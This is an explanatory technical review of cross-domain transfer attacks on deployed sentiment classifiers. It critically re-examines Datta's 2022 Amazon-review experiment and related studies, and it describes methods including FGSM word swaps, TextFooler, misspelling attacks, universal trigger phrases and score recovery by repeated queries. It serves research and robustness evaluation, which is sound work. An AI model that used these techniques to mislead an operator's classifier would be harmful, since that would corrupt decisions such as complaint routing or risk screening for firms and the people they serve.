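# Cross-domain transfer attacks on deployed sentiment classifiers

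## Sentiment classifiers in commerce and what an attacker needs to know

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts text by the opinion it expresses, most often into positive and negative. Firms use them on product reviews, social media posts and customer messages, usually because there are too many for staff to read. Since the output depends on the wording, an attacker can try to get a particular output by changing the wording. Researchers call a text an adversarial example if a person or program has edited it so that a model mislabels it but a human reader would still give it the original label.

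Finding such an edit normally takes many trials. In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot run those trials on the deployed classifier (the victim model) trains their own classifier (the surrogate model), crafts the text on that, and submits the result to the victim. The attack is cross-domain when the surrogate was trained on a different kind of text, with its own vocabulary and topics, such as film reviews when the victim was trained on reviews of baby products. *Learn2Weight* (Datta, 2022) proposed a version called the similar-domain attack, which uses a related domain and sends the victim no trial texts, and argued that it may be more practical than earlier attacks because it requires so little of the attacker. Whether it threatens commercial systems depends first on what those systems are and how much of them an outsider can already see.

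### What the classifiers take in and return

Amazon Comprehend is a text-analysis service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *DetectSentiment*, the reference page for Comprehend's sentiment function, lists two fields in a request: a text of up to 5 KB and a code for its language. The function returns one of four labels (positive, negative, neutral or mixed) and a score for each of the four. In the sample response in AWS's *Sentiment*, "positive" has a score of 0.950 and "negative" 0.009.

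Microsoft sells a similar function in Azure Language. It assigns each of three labels a confidence between 0 and 1, for the document and for every sentence, and reports the label with the highest confidence. An extra feature, opinion mining, ties the sentiment to particular attributes of a product or service. Google's Natural Language API returns a score and a magnitude instead of a label. The score's sign gives the direction of the opinion, and the magnitude gives its strength. Google Cloud's *Analyzing Sentiment* uses the example "Enjoy your vacation!", for which both numbers are 0.8.

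Customers want the scores so they can set thresholds, for example to act only on texts that are very probably negative. Attackers want them too, because the score changes slightly with each edit, so they can tell whether the edit helped.

AWS suggests running the comments under a blog post through Comprehend to learn whether readers liked it. Microsoft presents its function as a way to find out what people think of a brand, and its *Opinion Mining with the Text Analytics Client Libraries* uses the example of a hotel manager going through guest reviews. AWS also attaches Comprehend's scores to what customers say to chatbots built with its Lex service, which a firm could use to pass angry customers to staff. Complaint routing similarly puts strongly negative messages at the front of the queue. A trading firm can average the tone of news and posts about a company and treat the result as a signal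 to buy or sell.

The importance of a single text varies a lot across these uses. A brand monitor averages over thousands of posts, so one wrong label barely affects the result, whereas a complaint router acts on each message individually. Datta likewise says the attack works best against systems that base a decision on one text.

### What providers sell in 2026

Since about 2024, the large cloud providers have been steering customers from dedicated classifiers to large language models, which are general text generators that a customer instructs with a prompt written in ordinary words. The providers have moved at different speeds, starting with customised classifiers.

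Google's AutoML Text let customers train a text classifier on their own labelled examples. From September 15, 2024, Google Cloud offered customisation for sentiment only through prompts and tuning of its language model, Gemini, and it shut AutoML Text down on June 15, 2025. Microsoft retired custom sentiment analysis, which was still in preview, on January 10, 2025, and said it would prioritise custom features that use generative AI. It pointed customers to custom text classification, so a firm could still train a dedicated model on Azure with sentiment labels.

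The ready-made classifiers have lasted longer. Microsoft added sentiment analysis in three more regions in March 2025, and in October 2025 made it a tool that AI agents can call, which lets a language model send text to the old classifier. But Microsoft now lists the function under "Legacy capabilities" and will end support on March 31, 2029. It recommends that customers move existing workloads to the models in Foundry, its AI platform, and start all new projects there.

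Amazon has gone less far. It closed Comprehend's topic modelling, event detection and prompt safety classification to new customers from April 30, 2026. In *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, AWS (2026) suggests language models as a replacement for the first two and says the change does not affect Comprehend's other features, which include sentiment analysis.

In October 2026, a firm can still rent a ready-made, dedicated sentiment classifier from any of the three providers, but two of them have withdrawn their products for building custom ones. Provider catalogues are only a rough guide to what firms use, because firms keep old systems running for years and classifiers trained in-house never appear in the catalogues.

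The victim in laboratory studies, trained on one product category, resembles a custom classifier much more than a general service for all customers, and custom classifiers are in decline. Attackers may also lose access to numeric scores, since Google Cloud notes that AutoML Text supported confidence scores and Gemini does not. For sentiment, Google Cloud's *Model tuning for Gemini text models* suggests asking the model for a verbal rating such as "very likely". Such a coarse rating gives an attacker less information than a number with many decimal places.

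### How an edit flips a label

One of Datta's examples is a short film review that begins "Fast times at ridgemont high is a clever, insightful, and wicked film!" and goes on to say that it is not just another teen movie. A classifier trained on reviews of baby products labelled the review positive. The attack, crafted on a surrogate trained on DVD reviews, changed the opening to "Sooner days at ridgemont high is a sane, thoughtful, and wicked flick!" and turned the teen movie into an "adolescent flick". The baby-product classifier then labelled the review negative. Datta reports a confidence of 0.614 before the edits and 0.335 after, apparently the score for "positive" with a threshold of 0.5.

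During training, a classifier learns how strongly each word or pattern indicates praise or complaint. "Clever" and "insightful" probably counted strongly as praise, and "sane" less so. Each substitution removes a little of the evidence for praise, and after enough of them the total falls below the threshold for a positive label. A human reader still takes the sentence as praise because they know what it is about.

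This example also shows why such results need careful interpretation. The attack replaced seven of nineteen words and mangled the film's title, and the victim model had assigned its original label without high confidence, so seven clumsy synonyms picked at random might have had the same effect.

Edits to single characters can also work. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that finds the words that most affect the output and changes their spelling. A reader can still understand "insightfull", but a classifier may have no entry for that string or may split it into fragments that carry little weight, so it loses the evidence from the word.

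An attacker can search for word substitutions on a surrogate model without querying the victim classifier, provided that both give weight to roughly the same words. Two classifiers that learned the same task from similar text often do, so a swap that lowers the positive score in one tends to lower it in the other. The attacker can try hundreds of substitutions on the surrogate, keep the version that flips its label, and send the victim a single text. If the two models weigh the words differently, the attack fails, and without feedback from the victim the attacker may never find out.

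### Levels of attacker knowledge

The table orders attackers from best informed to least informed. A query here means one text that the attacker sends to the victim classifier and for which the attacker can see the output.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker must obtain | What the operator can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The victim's architecture, parameters and training data | All of these, unless the model is a public download |
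| Queries that return scores | A channel to the victim, and room for many queries | The scores, the channel, or high volumes of traffic |
| Queries that return labels | The same channel, usually with room for more queries | The labels, if results stay inside the firm, or high volumes of traffic |
| Surrogate trained on the victim's own data | A copy of the labelled training set | The training set, unless it is public |
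| Surrogate trained on a similar domain | Labelled text from a related domain, and knowledge of the victim's domain | At most, which domain the victim learned from |
| Knowledge of the task alone | Any labelled sentiment data | Only the fact that a classifier is in use |

With full access to the victim model, an attacker can calculate how its error changes with each part of the input, and edit the input accordingly. Liu and colleagues consider this impractical in most real situations, though useful to a firm testing its own model. It becomes practical when an operator runs a public model unchanged, because the attacker can download the same model.

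An attacker who can query the classifier for scores can replace that calculation with trial and error. TextFooler, a widely used method, removes the words of a text one at a time, records how far the score falls, and then tries synonyms for the most important words. A 100-word review takes 100 queries before the first substitution, and trying ten synonyms for each of ten words would add another 100. An operator that receives 200 near-copies of one review within a minute has a fair chance of noticing, and Liu and colleagues name query limits and detection as the likely obstacles to this kind of attack. An attacker can also train a copy of the classifier on its outputs, which is called model extraction.

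If the classifier returns only a label, most single edits produce no visible change. Attacks therefore tend to start with a text that already gets the wrong label and edit it back towards the original while the label stays wrong. Hiding the scores slows an attacker down but does not stop one. If a language model gives varying answers to the same text, an attacker can even recover a rough score by repeating the query. Google suggests that its own customers measure confidence this way, as the share of runs that yield the majority answer. An attacker can sometimes infer a hidden label too. If complaints labelled negative get a reply from a person within minutes and others get an automatic message, the sender can tell which label the complaint received.

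The usual ordering overlooks that the operator and the provider are often different firms. Microsoft states that Azure's sentiment analysis runs "as-is", with no customisation of the model for the customer's data. A hotel chain that uses it therefore gets the same labels and scores as anyone else with an Azure account. An attacker who correctly guesses the provider can open an account, craft the text on the same model that the hotel uses, and send the hotel only the finished version. The hotel cannot withhold the scores, because Microsoft sells them, and it sees no unusual traffic. Microsoft also supplies the function as a container that customers run on their own machines. Against such a victim, a surrogate from another domain is a poor substitute for the model itself, which the attacker can rent. Much the same is true of a prompted language model, except that the operator's prompt stays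 private and the attacker has to write a similar one. Transfer matters most when the operator built or tuned its own model, or when outsiders cannot tell whose model it uses.

Using a surrogate removes the need to query the victim, but the attacker may still rely on assumptions about it. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (Qin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), which studies images, points out that transfer attacks commonly assume that the surrogate was trained on the same dataset as the victim. The attacker then knows the victim's labels and input format without having to discover them. In text, attacks built on a surrogate with two labels may transfer imperfectly to Comprehend, which has four, because an edit that changes the surrogate's output from "positive" to "negative" may only change Comprehend's to "mixed".

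The last two rows of the table differ in whether the attacker knows the victim's domain. Datta's attacker has only a rough idea of the victim's task, yet chooses a domain similar to the victim's, which requires knowing what the victim's domain is. Someone who knows only that a sentiment classifier is in use somewhere would have to pick a domain blindly, or pool many domains and hope that one of them is close. In practice the victim's domain is rarely a secret (a hotel-booking site classifies hotel reviews), but a researcher who picks the closest domain for an experiment has still given the attacker that information.

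### Three meanings of "no access to target data"

Papers on these attacks often grant the attacker no access to "target data", and the phrase covers three situations that need not occur together.

An attacker may lack the texts on which the victim classifier was trained. This is realistic for commercial systems, because operators seldom publish their training sets, and a firm that rents a ready-made classifier may not know what it was trained on either.

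It can mean that the attacker never sees the victim's outputs. That is true of an in-house complaint router whose outputs stay inside the firm, but it isn't true of any service that sells its outputs to the public, or of the hotel chain in the Azure example.

It can also mean that the attacker has no text of the kind the victim receives, which is seldom true because reviews are public. A seller who wants to mislead a shopping site's classifier can copy reviews from that site, in the same product category, and use the star ratings as labels. The seller needs only a modest number of reviews; the benchmark in Datta's experiments has 2,000 Amazon reviews for each product category. The seller can then train a surrogate on the victim's domain without seeing the victim's training set.

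Text that customers send privately, such as support tickets and survey answers, is harder to collect, but someone with a motive to attack the classifier may already have some. Datta's example of a practical attack is a physician who rewords a patient's history to get past an insurer's hypothetical model of opioid risk, and a physician already has patient histories.

A realistic attacker on review text therefore falls somewhere between two rows of the table, with better data than a similar domain would provide but without the actual training set. Researchers had tested this case before Datta, training the surrogate and victim on separate parts of one dataset. Restricting the attacker to a different domain is informative because it shows how little an attacker could manage with, but it underestimates the resources available to someone attacking a public review site.

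### Measuring success

Two figures recur in this literature. After-attack accuracy is the share of edited texts that the victim still labels correctly, so a low value means a strong attack. Attack success rate is the share of texts the victim originally labeled correctly that it mislabels after the attack. If no edit turns a wrong label into a right one, either figure can be calculated from the other and the accuracy before editing. For example, if the victim labels 75% of the texts correctly before editing and 40% of the same texts after, the attack success rate is (75 − 40) / 75, or about 47%.

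Neither figure separates the attack from other causes of error. In Datta's test the edited texts themselves come from the attack domain, which is how a review of a high-school comedy reached a classifier for baby products. Such a victim makes more mistakes on film reviews whether or not anyone has edited them. This loss on unedited text from an unfamiliar domain is domain shift. Clumsy wording also costs some accuracy, whoever chose the words. A fair test therefore reports four accuracies for the same victim:

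- A, on unedited text from the target domain (the one the victim was trained on);
- B, on unedited text from the attack domain (the one the attacker's data come from);
- C, on the texts behind B after random edits;
- D, on the same texts after adversarial edits, which is the after-attack accuracy.

The whole fall from A to D then splits into three parts:

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

The term A − B is domain shift, B − C is the effect of ordinary noise, and only C − D measures what the attacker's method achieved. Suppose, for illustration, that A, B, C and D are 90%, 75%, 60% and 40%. A report of A and D alone would show a 50-point drop, of which 15 points come from domain shift, 15 from disturbing the words at all, and 20 from choosing the edits well. Random edits would count as successful on 20% of the texts that the victim classified correctly before any edits, compared with 47%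 for the attack.

The random-edit control, C, is informative only if the random edits differ from the adversarial ones solely in how they were chosen. Each text must receive the same number of edits, from the same list of synonyms, under the same limit on how far it may drift from the original. B, C and D must also come from the same texts. If B comes from a full test set and D from a selection of it, the selection may explain part of the difference between them. When C is missing, a partial check is possible on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Noise that carries no information about the label pushes accuracy towards 50% but not below it, so a D well under 50% suggests that the edits did more than add noise.

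An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Liu and colleagues produce K candidate texts for each original and count a success if any of them misleads the victim. If each candidate had an independent 20% chance, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Candidates that share an original are not independent, so the true gain is smaller, but a ten-try success rate still measures something different from a one-try rate. An attacker who never sees the victim's output cannot tell which candidate worked and would have to submit all ten, and ten near-identical reviews of the same pram are likely to attract attention.

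Datta's experiment, the most direct test of the similar-domain attack on sentiment classifiers, reports A, B and D, with no random-edit control.

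## The 2022 experiment with Amazon reviews

Datta, of the University of Oxford, presented the similar-domain attack in October 2022 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. The surrogate and the victim were trained on reviews of different categories of Amazon products. Datta fairly claims to be "among the first" to demonstrate such an attack. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported that phrases crafted on a classifier of single sentences from film reviews lowered the accuracy of a classifier of full IMDB reviews by 18% to 34%, but both datasets concern films, so they are closer to each other than books are to baby products. Training a surrogate on outside data has since become a standard option, and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) lists it as one that several studies have shown to work.

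Suppose the attack domain is magazines and the victim classifies book reviews. After training the surrogate, the attacker runs it on magazine reviews it was not trained on and discards any that the surrogate mislabels. A program edits the rest to make the surrogate mislabel them, and the attacker submits the edited reviews to the victim.

### Turning gradients into word swaps

The program that edits the reviews uses the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which researchers first developed for images. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the input, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM shifts every number by the same amount in that direction:

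x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ c(f, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, f the model, c the loss and ε the size of the shift. An image consists of numbers that can take almost any value, so the shifted input is also a valid image.

Text classifiers convert each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Because the vocabulary is finite, a shifted embedding almost never matches that of a real word, so the attack usually picks a real word whose embedding is close to the shifted one. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, "good" is at (0.8, 0.1), and the loss rises when the first coordinate falls and the second rises. Shifting each coordinate by 0.4 to raise the loss gives (0.4, 0.5). If "okay" is at (0.3, 0.4) and "great" is at (0.9, 0.2), the program replaces "good" with "okay" because "okay" is closer to the shifted point.

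Datta follows *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). Their version uses the gradient of the model's output instead of its loss. To replace a word, it chooses the dictionary word for which the change in embedding is closest to the desired direction. It replaces one word after another this way until the label flips. Papernot and colleagues tried it on 2,000 film reviews averaging 71 words, and made their model mislabel all of them by changing about nine words in each. The test was about as favourable to the attack as possible, because they had full access to the model and had trained it on those same reviews. The edits could be crude. For one negative review that began "I wouldn't rent this one", the program changed the label to positive by replacing "I" with "Excellent".

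Datta's appendix describes a looser procedure. The program picks positions in the text at random, replaces up to 40% of the words with the token nearest to the shifted embedding, and repeats this until the surrogate errs. The "perturbation rate" ε of 0.4 in the main paper therefore seems to mean a share of words, not the size of the shift. The gradient affects only the choice of replacements, and the surrogate's output determines when to stop. Because this procedure is so similar to fully random editing, a comparison between the two is especially important.

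### Reviews, models and measures of similarity

The reviews come from a public collection covering 25 Amazon product categories. Datta describes each category as having 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews and reports in the appendix that 20% were set aside for testing, or about 400 per category.

That description does not match the counts in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011). They found balanced sets of 2,000 reviews only for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and left out three categories that each had fewer than 400 reviews. Their table lists 2,390 magazine reviews and 4,091 baby-product reviews, including those they treated as unlabelled. In the training portions, 23% and 21% are negative, respectively. If the rest have the same shares, there are about 540 negative magazine reviews and 875 negative baby-product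 reviews. Datta may have used a fuller release of the data, or the test sets for these two categories may have been smaller or less balanced than Datta's paper states.

In the main experiment, the surrogate and victim are both LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time. Each has 64 cells and starts from GloVe, a public set of word embeddings.

Datta measures the similarity of two categories in two ways. Shared vocabulary is the overlap between the distinct words in each, and a higher value means the categories are more alike. Transfer loss is the victim's error rate on unedited text from the attack domain minus its error rate on text from its own domain, so a lower value means they are more alike. Transfer loss equals domain shift, A − B in the notation of the previous section, because error is one minus accuracy.

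### Results for nine pairs of categories

The table reproduces Datta's main results and adds two columns calculated from them, which show the loss from domain shift and the further loss from editing in percentage points. The experiment had no random-edit control, so the editing column combines the effect of ordinary noise with that of the attack. Rows marked "same" are for a surrogate trained on the victim's own category.

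| Victim's category (accuracy on it, A) | Attack category | Accuracy on unedited text, B | Accuracy on edited text, D | Shift, A − B | Editing, B − D | Shared vocabulary | Printed transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books (0.880) | Magazines | 0.745 | 0.395 | 13.5 | 35.0 | 0.455 | 0.000 |
| Books | Baby | 0.726 | 0.398 | 15.4 | 32.8 | 0.381 | 0.017 |
| Books | DVDs | 0.646 | 0.421 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 0.255 | 0.071 |
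| Books | Same | 0.880 | 0.525 | 0 | 35.5 | – | – |
| Magazines (0.960) | Baby | 0.673 | 0.343 | 28.7 | 33.0 | 0.381 | 0.010 |
| Magazines | DVDs | 0.663 | 0.366 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 0.345 | 0.022 |
| Magazines | Books | 0.739 | 0.381 | 22.1 | 35.8 | 0.260 | 0.079 |
| Magazines | Same | 0.960 | 0.570 | 0 | 39.0 | – | – |
| Baby (0.890) | DVDs | 0.652 | 0.386 | 23.8 | 26.6 | 0.255 | 0.050 |
| Baby | Books | 0.624 | 0.365 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 0.270 | 0.066 |
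| Baby | Magazines | 0.665 | 0.401 | 22.5 | 26.4 | 0.260 | 0.069 |
| Baby | Same | 0.890 | 0.632 | 0 | 25.8 | – | – |

Datta judges the attack by the gap between A and D, which averages 52.6 points over the nine cross-domain pairs. Domain shift accounts for 22.9 of those points and editing for 29.7. Shift makes up half of the gap or slightly more in three of the pairs: a book classifier attacked with DVD reviews, a magazine classifier attacked with DVD reviews, and a baby-product classifier attacked with book reviews.

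Separating out shift also changes the comparison with the same-domain attack. Editing lowers the book classifier's accuracy by 35.5 points in the same-domain attack and by an average of 30.1 points in attacks from other categories. For the magazine classifier the figures are 39.0 and 32.8, and for baby products they are almost equal. After-attack accuracy alone makes a surrogate from another category look much more dangerous than one from the victim's own, since the book classifier's accuracy is 0.525 on edited book reviews but only about 0.40 on edited reviews of other products. Taking out shift therefore removes most of the apparent conflict with *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey which found that attacks on text lose much of their effect away from the model and data on which the attacker crafted them.

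In relative terms, however, the attack was stronger across categories, where editing removed an average of 43% of the victim's accuracy on the unedited text, compared with 37% in the same-domain attack. A victim's predictions are probably less confident for reviews of unfamiliar products, so smaller edits may be enough to change its label.

### Other surrogates and other algorithms

Datta also tested five types of surrogate against the LSTM victim, using nine pairs drawn from books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. The victim's average accuracy after the attack was 0.350 with a convolutional network as the surrogate, 0.369 with BERT (a larger model that Google trained on general text), 0.392 with an LSTM, 0.422 with a GRU (a close relative of the LSTM) and 0.462 with logistic regression, the simplest of the five.

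Guessing the victim's architecture correctly brought no advantage here, so an attacker does not need to do it. Datta calls the attack "model-agnostic" on this basis. The choice of surrogate still made an average difference of 11 points, which fits with other work. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that attacks crafted on a more accurate model transfer better. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) treats architecture, word embeddings and model size as factors that affect transfer.

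Datta also claims, with less evidence, that the choice of algorithm would not affect the attack's performance. The paper names TextFooler among the alternatives, but all its attack results come from FGSM. There is good reason to expect a difference, because TextFooler looks for the words that matter most to the output, while Datta's program picks positions at random. TextFooler might therefore do better with the same number of edits. But it might do worse on a distant victim if the words that matter most to the surrogate are specific to the surrogate's category.

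### How much of the editing effect is the attack

The reported B covers the whole test set for the attack domain, whereas the reported D covers only the reviews that the surrogate labelled correctly. Those are probably the easier reviews, and the victim may have done better on them too.

The printed accuracies limit how large this filter's effect can have been. If the magazine surrogate was right on 96% of magazine reviews, like the magazine classifier in the table, the filter removed the other 4%. When the book classifier is attacked from magazines, its accuracy on the remaining reviews would then be 77.6% (0.745 / 0.96) if it had mislabelled all the removed ones, and 73.4% if it had labelled them all correctly. The loss from editing is therefore between 33.9 and 38.1 points, close to the 35.0 in the table. The range is wider for less accurate surrogates. For the magazine classifier attacked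 from books, it is 32.2 to 45.9 points.

The missing random-edit control leaves much more room for doubt. Datta's appendix does not include one either, so the only check available is the partial one against 50% from the previous section. All nine cross-domain results are below 50%. If random edits could not have pushed the book classifier below 50% on magazine reviews, then at least 10.5 points of its 35.0-point drop came from choosing the edits well. Across the nine pairs, this minimum ranges from 7.9 to 15.7 points.

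The check depends on the balance of the test set, which is uncertain for magazines and baby products. If 78% of the reviews were positive and the victim tended to label garbled text negative, accuracy could drop far below 50% even if the attack only garbled the text. The experiment with five kinds of surrogate is more convincing because it used only the four categories for which Glorot and colleagues confirm a balanced set. All 45 of its results are below 50%, though those for logistic regression are only slightly below, at 42.5% to 49.3%. So the edits probably did more than add noise, at least with the stronger surrogates.

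In the same-domain attack, though, accuracy stays between 0.525 and 0.632. Noise alone could have produced those figures.

An accuracy below 50% means that the edits pushed the victim model away from the original labels, but those labels may no longer be right, and Datta reports no test with human readers. In one of the four printed examples, a review of an exercise DVD, "a very good 60 minute workout" became "a awfully okay 60 minute exercise". A reader would take the second version as fainter praise, perhaps as no praise at all. The victim's confidence fell from 0.647 to 0.258, and part of that fall may be an accurate response to the new wording.

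Two of the other examples contain no clear praise even before editing. In one, a parent writes that a baby "seemed a little intimidated by the toys". In the other, a customer was "annoyed with having anything strapped across my belly". Both have a positive label, presumably because they are extracts from longer reviews that were favourable overall. After the edits the victim labelled them negative, as many people would have labelled the unedited extracts. Four examples are too few to show how often this happens, but Datta chose them to illustrate the attack.

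### Reviews of the wrong product

The experiment tests the victim classifier on text that a deployed one would seldom receive. A bookshop's classifier processes book reviews, and a moderator who found a pram review on a novel's page could delete it without knowing anything about adversarial examples. Datta's own example of a physician who rewords a patient's history is different, because the physician submits exactly the kind of text that the insurer's model is meant to process, and only the surrogate model comes from another domain.

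In the matching experiment, an attacker would train a surrogate on magazine reviews, use it to edit book reviews, and submit those to the book classifier. Domain shift would then affect the surrogate instead of lowering the victim's accuracy, because the surrogate would have to choose edits for text it classifies less accurately. Datta did not run this test. A surrogate trained on magazines would probably choose worse edits for book reviews than one trained on books, so the book classifier's accuracy would probably stay above the 0.525 from the same-domain attack.

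Some firms apply a classifier to text outside its training domain, for example when they have labelled data for only one product line. Domain shift already lowers the classifier's accuracy on text from honest customers, so an attacker adds only the loss caused by editing.

### Whether closer domains give stronger attacks

Datta concludes from the nine pairs that the attack is stronger when the two categories are more alike, and attributes this to features that vary between domains. If the conclusion is right, attackers could improve their chances just by finding a closer category. The evidence for it is weak, partly because several of the printed numbers conflict.

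The clearest discrepancy is in the transfer losses. By Datta's definition, they should equal the values in the table's shift column, which range from 0.135 to 0.297. The printed losses range from 0.000 to 0.079, and none of the nine matches. Glorot and colleagues, whom Datta cites for the measure, instead subtract the error of a model trained on the test domain, which here is the attack domain. For the book classifier on magazine reviews, that gives 0.255 − 0.040 = 0.215, but the printed value is 0.000. The other pairs for which the table allows this calculation do not match either.

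The shared-vocabulary figures are also hard to explain. The overlap between books and magazines is 0.455 when books are the victim's category and 0.260 when magazines are. The two could differ if each figure is the number of shared words divided by the size of the victim's vocabulary. But then the magazine vocabulary would be 1.75 times the size of the book vocabulary, and the baby-product vocabulary would be 1.47 times the size of the magazine vocabulary. Together these ratios would make the baby-product vocabulary 2.56 times the size of the book vocabulary, while the figures for books and baby products give a ratio of 1.41. Dividing by the attack domain's vocabulary leads to the same contradiction.

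The after-attack accuracies also contain mistakes. For the book classifier, Datta's text gives 0.398 for the attack from magazines and 0.421 for the attack from baby products, but the main table gives those values for baby products and DVDs respectively. A later table comparing defences repeats six of the nine accuracies but swaps two pairs. In the main table, the magazine classifier scores 0.343 when attacked from baby products and 0.381 when attacked from books, and the later table reverses these values. It also reverses the main table's values for the baby-product classifier, which are 0.386 for DVDs and 0.365 for books. Each swap is between results for the same victim classifier, so the averages given above are unaffected, but the ranking of the attack categories changes.

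The claim about similarity depends on that order. With the main table's values, shared vocabulary has a correlation of −0.22 with after-attack accuracy and 0.32 with the printed transfer loss. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Both have the sign that Datta reports, but with the later table's values they become 0.13 and −0.08, so both signs reverse. With nine pairs, a correlation must be about 0.67 or larger, positive or negative, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. That threshold assumes the pairs are independent, but these reuse the same few categories. The differences between individual results are also small. On 400 reviews, the sampling error of one accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points, and the gap between 0.395 and 0.398 is a single review.

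The editing effect alone supports the claim better. Its correlation with shared vocabulary is 0.65 with the main table's values and 0.41 with the later ones, so editing tended to reduce the victim's accuracy more when the categories had more words in common. This is plausible, since a surrogate is more likely to find words that matter to the victim if both were trained on similar text. The correlation could also arise because a victim that does well on the unedited reviews has more accuracy to lose.

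As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a direct criticism of the experiment. A replicator could easily add the missing control. The program already picks positions at random, so it would only need to choose each replacement at random from words close to the original and stop after the same number of edits, whether or not the surrogate had misclassified the review.

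## Other laboratory tests across datasets, tasks and models

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Examples in NLP*, Guzmán and Yaacoub tested the more realistic case that Datta left out, where the text matches the victim's domain and only the surrogate comes from another domain. Their work is a student poster that was not peer-reviewed, and it includes neither sample sizes nor a random-edit control.

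### Film reviews and a surrogate from elsewhere

Guzmán and Yaacoub downloaded ready-made classifiers, all versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Both models are pretrained on a large body of general text before they learn a particular task. The two students edited texts from the victim's own test set until the surrogate misclassified them, then measured the victim's accuracy on the successful edits. They chose this design to favor the victim as much as possible, since domain shift could not lower its accuracy on texts from its own test set.

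The poster reports tests with three attacks. TextFooler swaps in synonyms, DeepWordBug misspells words, and BAE substitutes words that BERT predicts would fit. Replacing a single word could change the predicted sentiment. In the poster's example, "The closest thing to the experience of space travel" went from positive to negative when BAE changed "experience" to "notion".

The table shows the share of the victim's accuracy that each attack removed. A loss of 30.8%, for instance, lowers the first victim's accuracy from 88.3% to about 61%. Rotten Tomatoes contains short extracts from film reviews, and IMDB contains full reviews.

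| Surrogate | Victim | Accuracy before | BAE | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB sentiment | Rotten Tomatoes sentiment | 88.3% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 24.0% |
| Twitter sentiment | Rotten Tomatoes sentiment | 88.3% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| Twitter irony | Rotten Tomatoes sentiment | 88.3% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Twitter irony | Twitter sentiment | 70.5% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
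| Rotten Tomatoes sentiment | IMDB sentiment | 95.0% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 7.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentiment | Twitter sentiment | 70.5% | 11.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

The poster also reports losses of 2% to 8% when the irony detector is the victim. It lists that detector's accuracy before the attack as 73.5% in one place and 84.7% in another, so at least one entry may be wrong.

The first three rows give the best evidence on the effect of the surrogate's training data because they share the same victim. Replacing the IMDB surrogate with one trained on tweets cut the losses by 41% to 60%, and the irony detector produced even smaller losses. A model trained to detect irony probably learned little about which words signal praise, so its results can serve as a rough substitute for the missing random-edit control. If edits chosen for an unrelated purpose lowered the victim's accuracy by 7% to 9%, then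 knowledge of sentiment accounts for about 17 to 23 percentage points of the loss with the IMDB surrogate, but only 3 to 11 with the Twitter surrogate. The substitute is imperfect because irony is partly related to sentiment and the irony detector's predictions may have flipped after fewer edits.

Some of the remaining loss may not be due to the attack either. Accuracy before the attack seems to be measured on the whole test set, while accuracy afterwards is measured only on texts that misled the surrogate, many of which may have been ambiguous to begin with. BAE can also change what a sentence means, since a word that fits the gap need not be a synonym, which is why Yuan and colleagues left it out of their own experiments.

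With the Twitter surrogate, BAE removed 17.4% of the Rotten Tomatoes classifier's accuracy and TextFooler removed 9.7%, which counts against Datta's claim that the choice of algorithm would not matter. TextFooler was the weakest of the three algorithms whenever the surrogate and the target both classified sentiment.

All these losses are smaller than in the Amazon experiment, where editing alone cut the victim's accuracy by an average of 43%. One likely reason is that the text is now unfamiliar to the surrogate instead of the victim. Datta also attacked LSTMs, while Guzmán and Yaacoub attacked pretrained models. In addition, Datta's program could replace up to 40% of the words, whereas TextFooler accepts only replacements that stay close in meaning. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

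### One phrase for every review

An attacker who wants to submit many reviews can put a universal trigger in front of each one instead of editing them separately. A universal trigger is a short phrase that tends to change a classifier's output on any text with a given label. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues describe a way to find triggers that read more like English than earlier ones such as "zoning tapping fiennes".

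Their program starts from a list of random numbers, which a text generator turns into a phrase. It puts the phrase in front of many reviews, calculates the classifier's loss, and works out how the loss would change with each of the random numbers. It then updates the list:

nₜ₊₁ = Π[nₜ + η · ∇ₙ L(F(x′), y)]

Here n is the list of numbers, x′ a review with the phrase in front, y its correct label, F the classifier, L the loss and η the step size. Π pulls the list back if it moves too far from its starting point, because distant lists tend to produce gibberish. The numbers can change by any amount, however small, and the generator always turns them into real words, so this method avoids Datta's problem of shifted embeddings that match no word.

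The program takes 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points to produce 256 candidate phrases. It ranks them by the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times a measure of how unlikely the phrase is under GPT-2, an early language model. A lower total is better. Song and colleagues also barred the program from using any word on a list of sentiment words, since a phrase such as "a terrible film" would change the opinion the text expresses.

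They tested the method on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. They had full access to an LSTM classifier, and the phrase "combined energy efficiency" lowered its accuracy on negative sentences from 82.6% to 20.0%. The best eight-word phrases lowered it to 8.6% on negative sentences, and from 89.0% to 27.0% on positive ones.

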